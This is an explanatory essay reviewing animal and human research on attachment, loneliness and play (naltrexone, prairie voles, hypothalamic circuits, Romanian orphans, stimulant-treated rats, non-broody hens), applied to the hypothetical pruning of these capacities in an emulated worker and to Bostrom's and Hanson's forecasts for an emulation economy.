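Doctors prescribe naltrexone for alcoholism and opioid addiction, and researchers can safely give it to healthy volunteers. Inagaki and colleagues gave each of 31 people naltrexone for four days and a placebo for another four, with a ten-day gap in between. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which pills were which. Each evening the volunteers rated how disconnected from others they had felt that day. On the last day of each course they came to the laboratory and read affectionate messages that the researchers had secretly collected from their friends and relatives.

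On days when they took the full 50-milligram dose of naltrexone, the volunteers felt less connected to others than on the matching placebo days, while their general mood stayed the same. A dose of 25 milligrams had no such effect. The laboratory results were less clear. At the first visit, the volunteers rated the messages so highly that the drug made no measurable difference. At the second, those on naltrexone felt less connected than those on placebo, but this compared two groups of about fifteen people each.

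The team also mentions earlier studies in which drugs of this kind reduced people's enjoyment of food and of winning at gambling. Naltrexone may therefore dull whatever reward is most valuable at the time, which for someone reading a loving message is a social one. An editor who copied its effect in Joan could not assume that only her feelings about other people would change.

Inagaki, Hazlett and Andreescu (2019), in *Naltrexone alters responses to social and physical warmth*, ran a larger test with 80 people, half of whom took naltrexone. The volunteers read messages from people close to them and from strangers while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Naltrexone reduced the response to loved ones' messages in the ventral striatum, which is important for reward, and in the middle insula. The volunteers on naltrexone also reported feeling less connected, but this difference was not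 statistically significant (p = 0.08). That p-value appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.16.

*Blocking mu-opioid receptors inhibits social bonding in rituals* reports two further studies, one in a laboratory and one in the field, in which people who took naltrexone before a group ritual felt less bonded afterwards than people who took a placebo. Løseth and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that blocking opioids slightly but fairly consistently reduces how connected people feel. They also note that nobody has tested in humans whether the comfort of being reunited with someone depends on opioids.

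These effects are modest for a drug that blocks the main opioid receptors throughout the brain. The volunteers still gave their families' messages high ratings. The opioid system is therefore probably one of several that maintain human attachment, and blocking it for a few days would not make Joan indifferent to Alice. Blocking it for years might do more. Løseth and colleagues raise the possibility that small effects accumulate until a person wants less company, but they treat this as an open question.

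### Pair bonds in prairie voles

Prairie voles, small rodents from the grasslands of North America, are well suited to studying why an animal bonds with one particular individual. A male and a female typically share a nest, raise their young together and stay together after mating, which is unusual among mammals. Closely related species such as the meadow vole do not pair up this way.

Researchers measure the bond with the partner-preference test. They house a male and a female vole together, often for a day, then tether one of the pair at one end of a three-chambered cage and a stranger at the opposite end. The untethered vole can move freely between them for three hours. A bonded vole spends much of that time huddled against its partner, and researchers commonly count a preference if it spends at least twice as long with the partner as with the stranger. The test distinguishes attachment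 from ordinary sociability, because a vole that merely liked company would huddle with either animal.

Oxytocin and vasopressin, two related hormones that also act as signals in the brain, help the bond form. In experiments in the 1990s, researchers infused oxytocin into the brains of female prairie voles that had not mated, and the females came to prefer the male they were housed with. Mated females did not develop this preference when researchers gave them a drug that blocks oxytocin receptors. Vasopressin has a similar role in males, and also contributes to bonded males' aggression towards strangers. Prairie voles have more oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens, and more vasopressin receptors in the nearby ventral pallidum, than vole species that do not pair up. Both regions are part of the brain's reward system.

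In a vole's nucleus accumbens, dopamine helps a partner preference form when it acts on D2-type receptors and prevents one from forming when it acts on D1-type receptors. After a male has lived with his partner for about two weeks, he has more D1 receptors there and attacks unfamiliar females. Blocking the D1 receptors reduces these attacks, so the increase probably helps protect the existing bond from a new one.

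Many researchers combine these findings into one explanation. Oxytocin and vasopressin help the animal recognise an individual, dopamine and opioids make the encounter rewarding, and when these signals coincide, the animal learns to associate the reward with that individual. This would explain why the animal bonds with a particular individual, which the opioid account does not. The simple version is probably incomplete, since prairie voles bred without oxytocin receptors can still form bonds.

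Most of these experiments stopped a new bond from forming, while an employer would want to weaken an old one. An edit to Joan's oxytocin signalling might stop her becoming attached to a new colleague but leave her as close as ever to her sister Alice, whom she has known all her life. The changes in the male vole's D1 receptors also suggest that an established bond depends on somewhat different chemistry from a new one. Joan's bond is also of a different kind, because it is with a sister and the voles in these experiments bonded with a mate.

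### Company as a regulated need

A vole's preference for its partner is separate from its wish for company in general. Løseth and colleagues describe a model of how the brain regulates that wish. A detector assesses the quality of social contact, a control centre compares this with the amount the individual needs, and an effector produces behaviour to correct any difference. The amount needed would vary from person to person.

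Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis*, looked for the cells responsible for social homeostasis in mice. They compared several strains and chose one that reacts strongly to isolation. According to Knowable Magazine's *Why we crave social interaction*, the team, from Dulac's laboratory, kept adult females alone for five days, except for ten-minute visits from a sister on days one, three and five, and recorded their brain activity.

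The Dulac Lab at Harvard found two groups of cells in the preoptic nucleus of the hypothalamus. One group is active while a mouse is alone and drives it to seek company. The other is active when the mouse rejoins others, and according to Harvard MCB's *Dulac Lab Identifies “Loneliness” Neurons in the Hypothalamus*, it inhibits the first group. Similarly, some hypothalamic cells drive eating and others stop it.

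A mouse needs touch to feel that it has had company. The Transmitter's *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice* reports that the reunion cells become active after a solitary mouse is touched, and that they then reduce its need for companionship. People also get comfort from a voice or a letter, so the comparison with them is loose. But if touch matters to people in a similar way, an emulated Joan whose colleagues were only text on a screen might stay lonely however many messages they sent. An employer who wanted to meet her social need cheaply might find that a virtual hug worked better than another chat channel.

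The need circuit is a more precise target for an editor than the opioid system, because silencing the first group of cells should reduce the wish for company without blunting every pleasure. It may still not be precise enough, because the cells that control parental behaviour are in the same small part of the brain, and the need cells connect with areas involved in emotion, reward and other bodily needs.

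In people, researchers have had to rely on short isolation and brain scans. In *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*, Tomova and her colleagues (2020) asked 40 healthy adults to spend ten hours alone without email, social media or fiction. On another day, the same people went ten hours without food. After each session, the team scanned their brains while they looked at pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities and flowers.

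After isolation, 36 of the 40 participants felt lonelier than before, and the group reported more craving for company and less happiness. On a scale from 0 to 100, craving averaged 66 for company after isolation and 80 for food after fasting. Craving for company also varied more from person to person.

The scans focused on the substantia nigra and ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region that is rich in dopamine cells and responds to craving for food and drugs. The result depended on how the team defined the region. With an anatomical map, pictures of food produced a stronger response after fasting than after isolation, but pictures of social activities produced about the same response after both. When the team used only the parts of each person's midbrain that responded most to reward and novelty, the social pictures produced a stronger response after isolation (p = 0.01).

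Isolation did not significantly raise the brain's response to social pictures compared with an ordinary day, which complicates the analogy with hunger. The clearest change was a weaker response to pictures of food. Tomova's team interprets this as deprivation narrowing the brain's motivation to whatever is missing. The team also trained a program to tell food from flowers using brain activity after fasting, then used it to tell social pictures from flowers after isolation. It was right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about as well with scans from the ordinary day. The volunteers' own reports are therefore better evidence of a craving for company than the scans.

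Hunger is also the stronger drive over a single day. In the laboratory experiment in *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, both hunger and loneliness grew with each hour, but going without food increased hunger almost twice as much as isolation increased loneliness.

Isolation may also affect wants that have nothing to do with company. *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation* found that mice ate more during a short isolation, and that the mice that ate most later showed the strongest preference for company. This is hard to reconcile with the weaker response to food that Tomova's team saw in people. However, the mouse study measured food eaten, while Tomova's team recorded brain responses to pictures, and neither study shows whether a lonely Joan would crave only company or look for other pleasures to replace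 it.

These findings weaken the case for using short-lived copies instead of an edit. A copy of Joan that starts the morning content and works alone for ten hours would have time to become lonely before it ended. Tomova's volunteers also knew exactly when they would see people again, which may have made the day easier. The employer could avoid much of this loneliness by letting copies work together, since social need does not require anybody in particular. The experiment did not test whether ten hours is enough for a copy to start missing Alice in particular.

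### Growing up without attachment

Harry Harlow's experiments on rhesus monkeys showed that infants need more than food. In work published in 1958, he took infants from their mothers soon after birth and gave them two dummy mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. Infants that got milk only from the wire dummy went to it to feed but spent most of the rest of the day clinging to the cloth one. When frightened, infants ran to the cloth dummy and calmed down.

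Harlow's group later kept infant monkeys in total isolation. Those isolated for three months were badly shaken when they came out, but most recovered. Those isolated for six months or a year rocked and huddled, and could not play with other monkeys or defend themselves. In 1971 Harlow and Stephen Suomi reported that monkeys isolated for six months largely recovered after regular time with normal three-month-old monkeys, which clung to them and then played with them. The recovery makes it hard to say how much of the damage came from lacking a mother, since isolation had also deprived the monkeys of play.

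The Bucharest Early Intervention Project provides the best evidence on human children, because it randomly assigned them to different kinds of care. The project began in 2000 with 136 children, aged from about six months to two and a half years, who were living in Romanian institutions. Half were assigned to foster families that the project recruited and supported, and half to the usual arrangements. The researchers also followed a group of local children who had always lived with their families.

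| Outcome | Usual institutional care | Foster care | Always with their families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securely attached at 42 months | About 18% | About 49% | About 65% |
| Average IQ at 54 months | 73 | 81 | 109 |

Foster care improved both outcomes, but on average the fostered children did not catch up with those who had always lived with a family. Children who moved before about age two tended to do better than those who moved later. This suggests a sensitive period in which a child most needs a steady caregiver.

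The trial shows that family care helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from attachment. A child in an institution has a series of busy caregivers on shifts, and gets less conversation, play and individual attention than a child in a family. Better conversation alone might raise a child's IQ. A later analysis by Katie McLaughlin and colleagues provides some evidence that attachment itself matters. Fostered girls had less anxiety and depression than girls under usual care, and their more secure attachments statistically accounted for the difference.

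Early isolation also changes the prefrontal cortex. Nishihata, Yoshino and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of juvenile social isolation on excitability of prefrontal pyramidal cells*, housed male mice alone for two weeks, from day 21 to day 35 of life, and then returned them to their littermates. About a month later, the prefrontal cells that send signals towards the cerebellum still received fewer excitatory inputs than in other mice, and cells that project to the thalamus fired more readily, so the changes lasted well beyond the isolation. In people, Anqueira-González and Canetta (2026), in *The role of sensory experience in the maturation of prefrontal cortical circuits*, link institutional rearing, maltreatment and poverty to smaller volumes in parts of the same region, although these hardships often occur together, which makes their effects difficult to separate.

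As with play, these findings concern the young, and the risk for an adult like Joan depends on what she still uses attachment for.

### What attachment does for adults

Attachment can make danger easier to bear. In a 2006 study by James Coan and colleagues, 16 married women lay in a scanner while signals warned them that they might receive an electric shock. When a woman held her husband's hand, brain regions that respond to threat were less active than when she held nobody's. A stranger's hand helped too, but less. The husband's hand had the strongest calming effect on women with the happiest marriages. The sample was small, but the result matches the common experience of wanting a particular person in a crisis. After a bad contract dispute, a Joan without attachment could still get some comfort from whoever was at the next desk, but probably less than she used to get from Alice.

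Løseth and colleagues describe a broader theory that people treat close relationships as a resource for dealing with difficulties. On this theory, someone coping alone has to put more effort into the same problem. They cite evidence that isolation makes people more tired than going without food does, which suggests that company is more than a pleasant distraction.

Grief shows how long an attachment can last after the person has died. In a 2008 study, Mary-Frances O'Connor and colleagues scanned 23 women who had lost a mother or sister to breast cancer while showing them pictures and words that recalled her. Regions involved in pain responded in all the women. In the 11 with prolonged and severe grief, the nucleus accumbens also responded, more strongly in those who reported more yearning. This region helps voles form bonds, and it seems to be active in people who cannot give one up. Their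 yearning may resemble craving for a drug, but the scans cannot show whether the brain activity causes it.

Voles show something like grief too. Oliver Bosch and colleagues separated male prairie voles from a female partner or from a brother, then put them under stress, for example by making them swim. Males that had lost a partner gave up struggling sooner than males that had not, but losing a brother had no such effect. Both groups had lost company, so the difference must come from the bond with the partner. An employer who copied Joan a thousand times would create a similar problem, because each copy would remember being close to Alice, and Alice could not keep up with them all.

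Long isolation does more harm than the effects of short isolation would suggest. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* reviews animal experiments and finds that the effects are broadly similar when isolation lasts from an hour to a week, with animals seeking company more eagerly. After at least two weeks, different effects appear and get worse with time, and the animals may become hostile or avoid others.

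People may show a hint of the same change. Tomova's volunteers all had active social lives, but those who were lonelier before the experiment craved company less after ten hours alone, and their midbrains responded less to the social pictures. Chronic loneliness might reduce the drive that would normally end it, or people with a weaker drive might become lonely more often. The study measured each person's long-term loneliness only once, so it cannot distinguish these two explanations.

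The evidence on how isolation affects thinking is weaker. In 2019 Alexander Stahn and colleagues studied nine people who had spent 14 months at an Antarctic research station. Part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, had shrunk by about 7% compared with people who had stayed at home. Those who lost more volume did worse on tests of attention and spatial reasoning. But the expedition members had each other for company and lived through months of darkness in the same few rooms, so the loss could come from monotony as much as from missing their families.

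Prisoners in solitary confinement are closer to being alone, and many report anxiety, depression and trouble concentrating. Researchers disagree about how much of this the isolation causes. Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues followed prisoners in Colorado for a year and found that those in solitary mostly did not get worse, and that their symptoms changed much as other prisoners' did. Critics replied that the study relied heavily on questionnaires, and that some of the comparison prisoners had also spent time in isolation. Long isolation probably harms some adults badly and others much less. The prisoners who suffered least may have needed company least to begin with, and an editor would presumably try to make Joan more like them.

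## What happens when play or attachment is weakened by drugs, genes or breeding

Scientists and breeders have used drugs, gene deletion and selective breeding to weaken capacities related to play and attachment in animals. Nobody has removed play or attachment from a person to see how they would work afterwards. Anyone editing an emulated worker would want to know how far the capacity fell in each animal case and what else changed.

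### Drugs that stop rats playing

Methylphenidate, a stimulant often sold as Ritalin and prescribed for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), reduces play in young rats. *Psychostimulants and social behaviors* (Cid-Jofré, Bahamondes and colleagues, 2024) reviews an experiment in which doses of 0.3 to 3 milligrams per kilogram of body weight reduced play, with larger doses reducing it more. The rats still sniffed and groomed each other as much as before.

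However, the drugged rats were less fun to be with. Rats usually come to prefer a chamber where they have met a playful partner, but Vanderschuren and colleagues report that they did not when the partner was on methylphenidate. If people are similar, editing out Joan's jokes would make the office duller for her colleagues.

Other drugs have a similar effect. In the table below, the risperidone result comes from Achterberg and colleagues' 2024 experiments on neurexin-1α, and the rest come from Cid-Jofré's review.

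| Drug | How the rats received it | Play | Sniffing and grooming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate (stimulant) | Injection under the skin | Less | No change |
| Amphetamine (stimulant) | Injection under the skin | Less | No change |
| Amphetamine | Infusion into the nucleus accumbens | More, at low doses | Not stated |
| Modafinil (wakefulness drug) | Daily injections for two weeks | Less | No change |
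| Risperidone (antipsychotic) | Single doses before the test | Less | No reliable change |

Amphetamine reduced play when it reached the whole body and increased it when it reached only part of the reward system. A chemical's effect on play therefore depends on where it acts as well as which chemical it is.

*Methylphenidate and Atomoxetine Inhibit Social Play Behavior* (Achterberg, van Kerkhof and colleagues, 2015) tested where in the brain methylphenidate acts to reduce play. The researchers implanted fine tubes in the brains of young male rats, infused the drug into one of nine regions in both members of a pair, and counted pounces and pins for 15 minutes. Play fell when the drug went into either of two parts of the prefrontal cortex (the anterior cingulate and infralimbic areas), the basolateral amygdala or the habenula, but not when it went into the other five regions. The infusions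 that reduced play did not make the rats less active or less interested in sniffing each other.

Atomoxetine, an ADHD drug that raises noradrenaline, also reduced play when put directly into the same four regions. Researchers later blocked one type of noradrenaline receptor in the two prefrontal areas to protect play, but methylphenidate given to the whole body still suppressed it. They concluded that the drug acts through several parallel routes. An editor could probably reduce Joan's playfulness from more than one place in her brain, and repairing only one of them might not restore it.

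The team does not know why the infused rats played less. The drug might have made them more restrained, less able to respond to a partner's unpredictable moves, or less likely to find play rewarding. A Joan edited the same way might think of a joke and hold it back, fail to keep up with banter, or find it boring.

The edit looks clean partly because the experimenters measured few other behaviours. Cid-Jofré and colleagues describe a study in which nursing mice given methylphenidate took longer to fetch their pups back to the nest, and fewer of them fetched any. In a strain of aggressive mice, a low dose reduced both attacks and social contact, while a higher dose increased attacks. These results come from mice, and the doses were mostly higher than the smallest that reduced play in rats. Still, a drug that leaves sniffing and grooming unchanged over 15 minutes may affect other social behaviour.

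Play also recovers when the drug stops. Male rats that received methylphenidate twice a day for two weeks played normally five days after the last injection. Cid-Jofré and colleagues take this as a sign that the length of exposure matters, but the rats had no drug in their bodies when the researchers tested them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effects of a permanent edit.

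### Panksepp's worry about children

Panksepp thought these findings should worry parents. In *Play, ADHD, and the Construction of the Social Brain* (2008), he argued that many children diagnosed with ADHD might simply have a strong, unsatisfied wish to play, which stimulants would suppress. By his figure, more than ten million American children were taking such drugs. He believed that physical play helps the frontal lobes mature, and reported that it changed the activity of almost a third of the 1,200 genes his group monitored in the rat cortex. He doubted that stimulants would have the same effect.

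He also feared that stimulants would strengthen other wants. In his experiments, rats repeatedly exposed to these drugs later became keener on food and sex as well as on drugs. This result suggests that a Joan without play could become more interested in other rewards, rather than caring only about contracts as an employer might hope.

Panksepp admitted that he had "not a scintilla of real clinical evidence" for his worry about long-term effects on children. He set out predictions for others to test, the first being that stimulants reduce children's urge to play.

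The evidence on children's social lives is more encouraging than he expected. Cid-Jofré and colleagues cite a review of 15 studies of children aged 6 to 14 with ADHD, which concluded that methylphenidate seems to help them recognise emotions and get into fewer conflicts after some weeks of treatment, though the reviewers warned that the results were mixed. The findings do suggest that a drug that suppresses play in rats need not make people worse company. They don't settle the question about play, because a child could get on better with classmates and still want to romp with them less. These children also had social difficulties that the drug could relieve, which Joan doesn't have.

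### Rats bred to chirp

Breeding changes an animal for life, so it resembles pruning more closely than a drug does. Panksepp and Burgdorf tickled young rats and bred one line from those that gave the most 50-kHz chirps, one from those that gave the fewest, and one at random. *50-kHz chirping (laughter?) in response to conditioned and unconditioned tickle-induced reward* (2000) reports that the lines separated within four generations. Rats from the high-chirping line played more than the others, avoided the tickling hand less, and learned faster when tickling was the reward.

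The lines also differed in ways that the researchers had not bred for. *The effects of selective breeding for differential rates of 50-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations* (Burgdorf, Panksepp and colleagues, 2009) reports that high-line adults entered the exposed centre of an open arena more often, which suggests less anxiety. They were also less aggressive and more likely to prefer weakly sweetened water. High-line pups showed less separation anxiety, although pups of both lines called about equally when exposed to an uncomfortable temperature.

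Breeding rats for how much they chirp when tickled also changed their anxiety, aggression and separation distress. The rats bred to chirp less would worry an employer more, since they seemed more prone to stress. If the same traits are linked in people, an edit that made Joan less playful might also make her more anxious and quarrelsome.

The case against breeding play down is weaker than it looks, because the low line may not have lost much. In *Breeding for 50-kHz positive affective vocalization in rats*, Burgdorf, Panksepp and colleagues (2005) found that after five generations the low line chirped about as much as randomly bred rats, and that most of the gap between the lines came from the high line chirping more. Comparing the two lines is therefore better evidence of what a rat gains from extra cheerfulness than of what it loses by having less than normal.

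A rat can play without chirping. *Social Behavior and Ultrasonic Vocalizations in a Genetic Rat Model* describes experiments on surgically muted rats. Pairs with one muted rat still played, though some of their defensive moves changed, and other rats were as willing to play with a muted partner as with one that could chirp.

Breeders can also select on separation distress. Spence, Aslam and colleagues (2016) studied rats from lines bred for how often pups called when isolated (*Vocal coselection in rat pup ultrasonic vocalizations*). They note that this selection altered some brain systems and emotional behaviours throughout life. They also found that it had changed the calls themselves, with pups from the low-calling line making shorter ones.

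Lesch, Orozco and colleagues (2020), in *Selection on ultrasonic call rate in neonatal rats*, studied adult rats after 57 generations of breeding for how often pups made ultrasonic calls. They expected the lines to differ as adults in their ultrasonic calls but not in their lower calls, which people can hear. Instead, only the lower calls differed. Even after so many generations of selection on one trait, the researchers could not predict where its side effects would appear in adults.

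### Mice and voles without a receptor

Breeding changes many genes at once, whereas deleting a single gene lets experimenters see what depended on it. In 2004 Anna Moles and colleagues reported that mouse pups without the gene for the mu-opioid receptor called less than normal pups when separated from their mothers. They called as much as normal pups in the cold or when they smelled an unfamiliar male, so they could still call and be distressed. They also showed no preference for their own mother's scent.

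Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the edit an employer might want. With the same change, Joan might complain about a cold office but not about a month without Alice. But the receptor has other functions. Morphine does not relieve pain in mice that lack it, and other researchers found that such mice would not work as hard for food. The change might therefore also make Joan care less about her pay.

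Prairie voles show that an edit can remove a part that seems essential to bonding without removing the bond. Drugs that block the oxytocin receptor stop females bonding with a mate, so many scientists expected voles without the receptor to be unable to pair up. Kristen Berendzen and colleagues tested this in 2023 with three lines of voles lacking a working gene for it. Males and females without the receptor still preferred their mates to strangers. The females gave birth, and the parents cared for their young and raised pups to weaning.

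One explanation is that these voles grew up without the receptor, so their brains had time to develop another way to form bonds, while an adult brain given a drug does not. Another is that the drugs also affected other receptors, such as those for vasopressin. An edit to Joan's adult brain would resemble the drug at first. But if she kept learning for years, her brain might compensate as the voles' brains may have done, and her attachments might return.

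The voles' friendships did suffer. In 2025 Annaliese Beery's group at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that female voles without the receptor took up to a week to prefer a familiar female companion, compared with about a day for normal females. When several pairs shared an enclosure, the females without the receptor mixed with strangers instead of staying near their companions. They pressed a lever more for their mate than for an unfamiliar male, but no more for a friend than for an unfamiliar female. They were also less aggressive towards strangers.

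An employer who moves workers between teams might welcome this result. A Joan like these voles would stay close to a spouse, be slower to make friends at work, and care little which colleagues sat beside her. Nobody knows whether her bond with a sister would be more like a mating bond or a friendship.

Stimulants can also interfere with new pair bonds. Cid-Jofré and colleagues describe male prairie voles that received amphetamine once a day for three days. They mated as often as other males but did not come to prefer their partners. Blocking D1 dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens prevented this effect. In females, amphetamine also impaired the preference, and infusing oxytocin into the prefrontal cortex restored it. The voles therefore kept the capacity to bond, at least in the short term, and the drug had only stopped them from using it.

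### Hens that no longer sit on their eggs

Poultry breeders have already removed a social behaviour to increase output. A broody hen stops laying, sits on her eggs for about three weeks, and cares for any chicks that hatch. Farmers who sell the eggs and hatch replacement chicks in incubators don't need hens to do this, and during the twentieth century breeders selected hens that did not go broody.

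Some breeds of hen have lost almost all broodiness. White Leghorns, the ancestors of most commercial hens that lay white eggs, almost never go broody, while Silkies and many bantams still do so readily. Breeds that started out broodier changed slowly. A long breeding programme in Massachusetts cut the share of Rhode Island Red hens that went broody from a large majority to a small minority, but not to zero.

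White Leghorn hens rarely brood, but they seem to have kept much of what brooding requires. In 2002 Michael Romanov, Peter Sharp and colleagues reported that when they crossed Leghorns with bantams, many of the daughters went broody. The breeders had apparently changed the genes that control whether brooding starts and left most of the behaviour intact. This fits reasonably well with Hanson's expectation that emulations would keep reduced versions of the big human capacities.

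Breeding broodiness out of hens increases egg output, but it is hard to isolate how much. A hen that lays six eggs a week would lose about thirty eggs to each broody spell if she stopped laying for five weeks, counting the time she takes to start again. Modern commercial hens lay around 300 eggs a year or more, but better feed, artificial light and direct selection for egg numbers explain much of that. The effect is easier to test in turkeys, because many turkey hens still go broody. When researchers immunised turkey hens against a hormone that helps trigger brooding, the hens laid more eggs.

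Researchers know much less about how the loss feels to the hens, or whether they feel it at all. A non-broody hen avoids the weight loss that comes with weeks of sitting. But she still badly wants a nest shortly before she lays, and will push through heavy doors to reach one. In a bare cage, she paces. Breeders removed the sitting but not the search for a nest, so a hen can want something her cage does not provide. Joan could be in a similar position if an editor removed her habit of ringing Alice but missed the part of her that wants to hear from Alice.

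A hen also uses calcium from her bones to make eggshells, and rebuilds some of the lost bone when she stops laying. A hen that never pauses to sit on eggs misses one chance to rebuild it. Broken bones are common in commercial flocks, but high egg production may account for most of that damage, so the loss of broodiness is at most a contributing cause.

Some of the harm is to the chicks, which tend to be more fearful and more likely to injure each other by pecking when raised without a hen. This harm would be easy to miss in records of how many eggs each hen lays.

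Hens are poor evidence for what would happen inside a human brain. They are birds, and their brains are organised differently from Joan's. Broodiness is also caregiving rather than attachment, since a hen will sit on another hen's eggs or even on a golf ball. Hens do show that producers will breed out a social behaviour that interrupts production if they can.

### Does the brain have a part for each emotion?

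An editor's chances of success depend partly on whether Panksepp was right that the brain has distinct systems for play and separation distress. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett disagrees. She thinks the brain builds each episode of emotion from general ingredients, such as pleasant or unpleasant bodily feeling, memory and learned concepts, so Joan's grief on one day may share little brain activity with her grief on another.

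Barrett's side relies heavily on brain scans. In 2012 Kristen Lindquist, Barrett and colleagues pooled many imaging studies and found little evidence that any brain region responds to only one emotion. Panksepp objected that scanners image small, crowded structures deep in the brain poorly, and that people lying still looking at pictures rarely feel strong emotion. He considered his own tests with electrical stimulation better evidence.

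Barrett can accept the results of those tests and still disagree. The tests show that the brain has a circuit for an action such as attack, but anger and attack can each occur without the other. The dispute is about whether that circuit is also the core of the emotion.

LeDoux, who traces feelings to higher cortical regions, accepts that mammals inherit circuits for behaviours such as defence and feeding. He argues that these circuits do not produce feelings by themselves, because people's bodies can react to a threat they do not consciously see, and because drugs that make rodents behave less fearfully have often disappointed as treatments for anxious patients. Against this, Panksepp cited his stimulation tests and children born without most of their cortex, who still laugh and cry. LeDoux replies to the tests that animals and people can learn from rewards and punishments without conscious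 feeling.

These theories predict different results when an editor tries to stop Joan missing Alice. If Panksepp is right, the editor could turn down PANIC/GRIEF, and Joan's calls and longing would both fade. Her other emotions might change less, although CARE and SEEKING probably overlap with PANIC/GRIEF.

On Barrett's view, no such control exists. Joan builds her longing from the same ingredients as homesickness or worry about a deadline, so an edit strong enough to remove it would dull much else. A weaker edit might fail, because she could build the same feeling from what remained.

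If LeDoux is right, an edit to the deep circuit might stop Joan reaching for the phone while she still longed to hear from Alice. The employer would see a success in the log and would learn of her longing only by asking her.

The animal experiments partly support each side. Mouse pups without the mu-opioid receptor called less when separated but just as much in the cold, a selective effect of the kind Panksepp's theory predicts. Rats bred for chirping also differed in anxiety, aggression and preference for sweet tastes, which fits either Barrett's idea that the brain uses general ingredients or a single system with wide influence. None of these experiments can answer LeDoux, because the researchers measured behaviour and could not ask the animals how they felt, though emulations could at least describe their feelings.

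### How emulation would change the experiments

Someone editing an emulation could be far more precise than anyone working with rats. Achterberg and van Kerkhof's team had to operate on each animal and infuse a drug that spread through the surrounding tissue. An editor could weaken one kind of receptor in the habenula and nowhere else, or switch the change on at the start of a shift and off at the end, but only if the emulation included that receptor.

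Emulations would also allow better comparisons than rats do. Rat researchers compare different animals, or test the same animal on different days, when the first test may affect the second. An editor could start two identical copies of Joan at the same moment, change one, and give both the same contracts.

When an editor runs trials on thousands of copies, some edits will look like improvements by luck. Suppose Joan checks 100 contracts a day on average, with a standard deviation of five, and the editor tries a thousand edits that do nothing, each for one day. The best of the thousand will probably check about 116, because the highest of a thousand random draws lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. An editor who kept that version would be choosing it for one lucky day. Testing it again on fresh copies would reveal the mistake with little extra work.

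Damage that appeared slowly would cost more to find. At a thousand times human speed, an edited Joan could live through a year in under nine hours and a decade in less than four days. But the higher speed would not lower the rent for each year of experience. A firm that wanted to follow a thousand copies for a decade would pay for 10,000 years of experience, and many firms would run much smaller or shorter tests instead.

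Testing the edit on a thousand copies of Joan would also show only how it affects one person. Rats of different strains can respond differently to the same treatment, and an edit that works well on Joan might ruin the next hire. Some effects would show up only in her colleagues. To find out whether they enjoyed their work less, as rats seemed to enjoy play less when their playmates were drugged, the editor would have to run copies of them too. Trials that went badly would harm the emulated people in them.

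If an edit went wrong, the editor could restore Joan from a file saved beforehand, which no laboratory can do for a rat. She would lose everything she had learned since the file was saved. If the firm noticed the damage after three months, she would no longer know the clients she had met in that time, and her sister Alice would still remember that Joan hadn't rung for three months.

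## The dispute over whether a competitive emulation economy would keep play and love

Joan's employer might decide that pruning her was too risky. In a competitive market that decision might not last, because a rival whose edited workers checked more contracts for the same rent could charge less and take the employer's clients. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks such competition could remove most of what people value in life. Hanson thinks play and love are useful enough to survive it, at least for a while.

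### Bostrom's all-work future

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two futures that begin with emulation, which he calls uploading. In one, emulated people hand over arithmetic, language and eventually their personal decisions to specialised modules, until no whole person is left. In the other, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers stay conscious but stop doing things for their own sake. He lists humour, love, game-playing, friendship, parenting and sport among the things they might lose. The minds that spread fastest might do nothing but drab, repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

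He does not claim that this will happen. He wants to weaken the assumption that evolution will keep producing things we value because it has produced so many already. He argues partly that our own history is a biased sample. Even if life nearly always died out before intelligent observers evolved, the few observers who did evolve would look back on a long record of progress.

The other part concerns traits that outlive their usefulness. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but few men do. Our desires evolved in a different world, and selection has not caught up because human generations are long. Copied emulations need no childhood, so Bostrom thinks their population could double within days. He thinks it could grow far faster than any economy, until average income fell so low that people could hardly afford to make copies. Hanson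 also expects wages near subsistence, but he and Bostrom disagree about whether workers that poor would keep their sense of humour.

People joked and danced long before modern conditions made any of their habits out of date, so Bostrom considers another reason why such behaviour might be useful. A display that takes a lot of effort or resources can prove a quality that is hard to see. A peacock that survives with a huge tail must be fit, and someone who can keep a dinner table laughing probably has a quick mind. If emulated workers still had to prove such qualities to each other, play might survive as a way to do so.

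Bostrom doubts that the need for costly displays would preserve play. Many animal displays exist to attract mates, and emulations would not need mates to reproduce. Lenders already trust bank statements more than expensive watches, and an auditor who could inspect an emulation's mind directly might certify its abilities more cheaply than the emulation could demonstrate them. Even if costly displays survived, they might not be worth having. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth, and emulations might keep a similar practice while abandoning music.

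Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, extends the argument to mood. Owners could adjust an emulation's feelings with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, and would choose whichever mood made it most productive. Bostrom claims that nobody knows which mood that would be. It might be joyful eagerness, in which case he thinks the emulation economy could be close to paradise. Or it might be a sullen or anxious determination to avoid mistakes, since happier workers might waste effort on fanciful ideas.

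Neither mood guarantees that Joan would play. An eager Joan might love contracts so much that the fiddle bored her.

### Hanson's sociable workers

Hanson's forecast is less bleak, though it includes twelve-hour working days. He expects groups under heavy pressure to swear, insult and tease each other, as people in high-stress jobs do now. Employers would typically copy whole teams, and a team would socialise mostly among its own members until it ended or retired.

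In the introduction to *The Age of Em*, Hanson explains that ems have this inward-looking social life because it keeps a team's productivity steady. He also suggests that firms would not try to cure a depressed or lovesick worker and might instead go back to a version saved before the trouble began. Joan could therefore keep the capacity for love but lose any love affair that interfered with her work. She could go on joking with the other contract checkers, but Alice would be an outsider.

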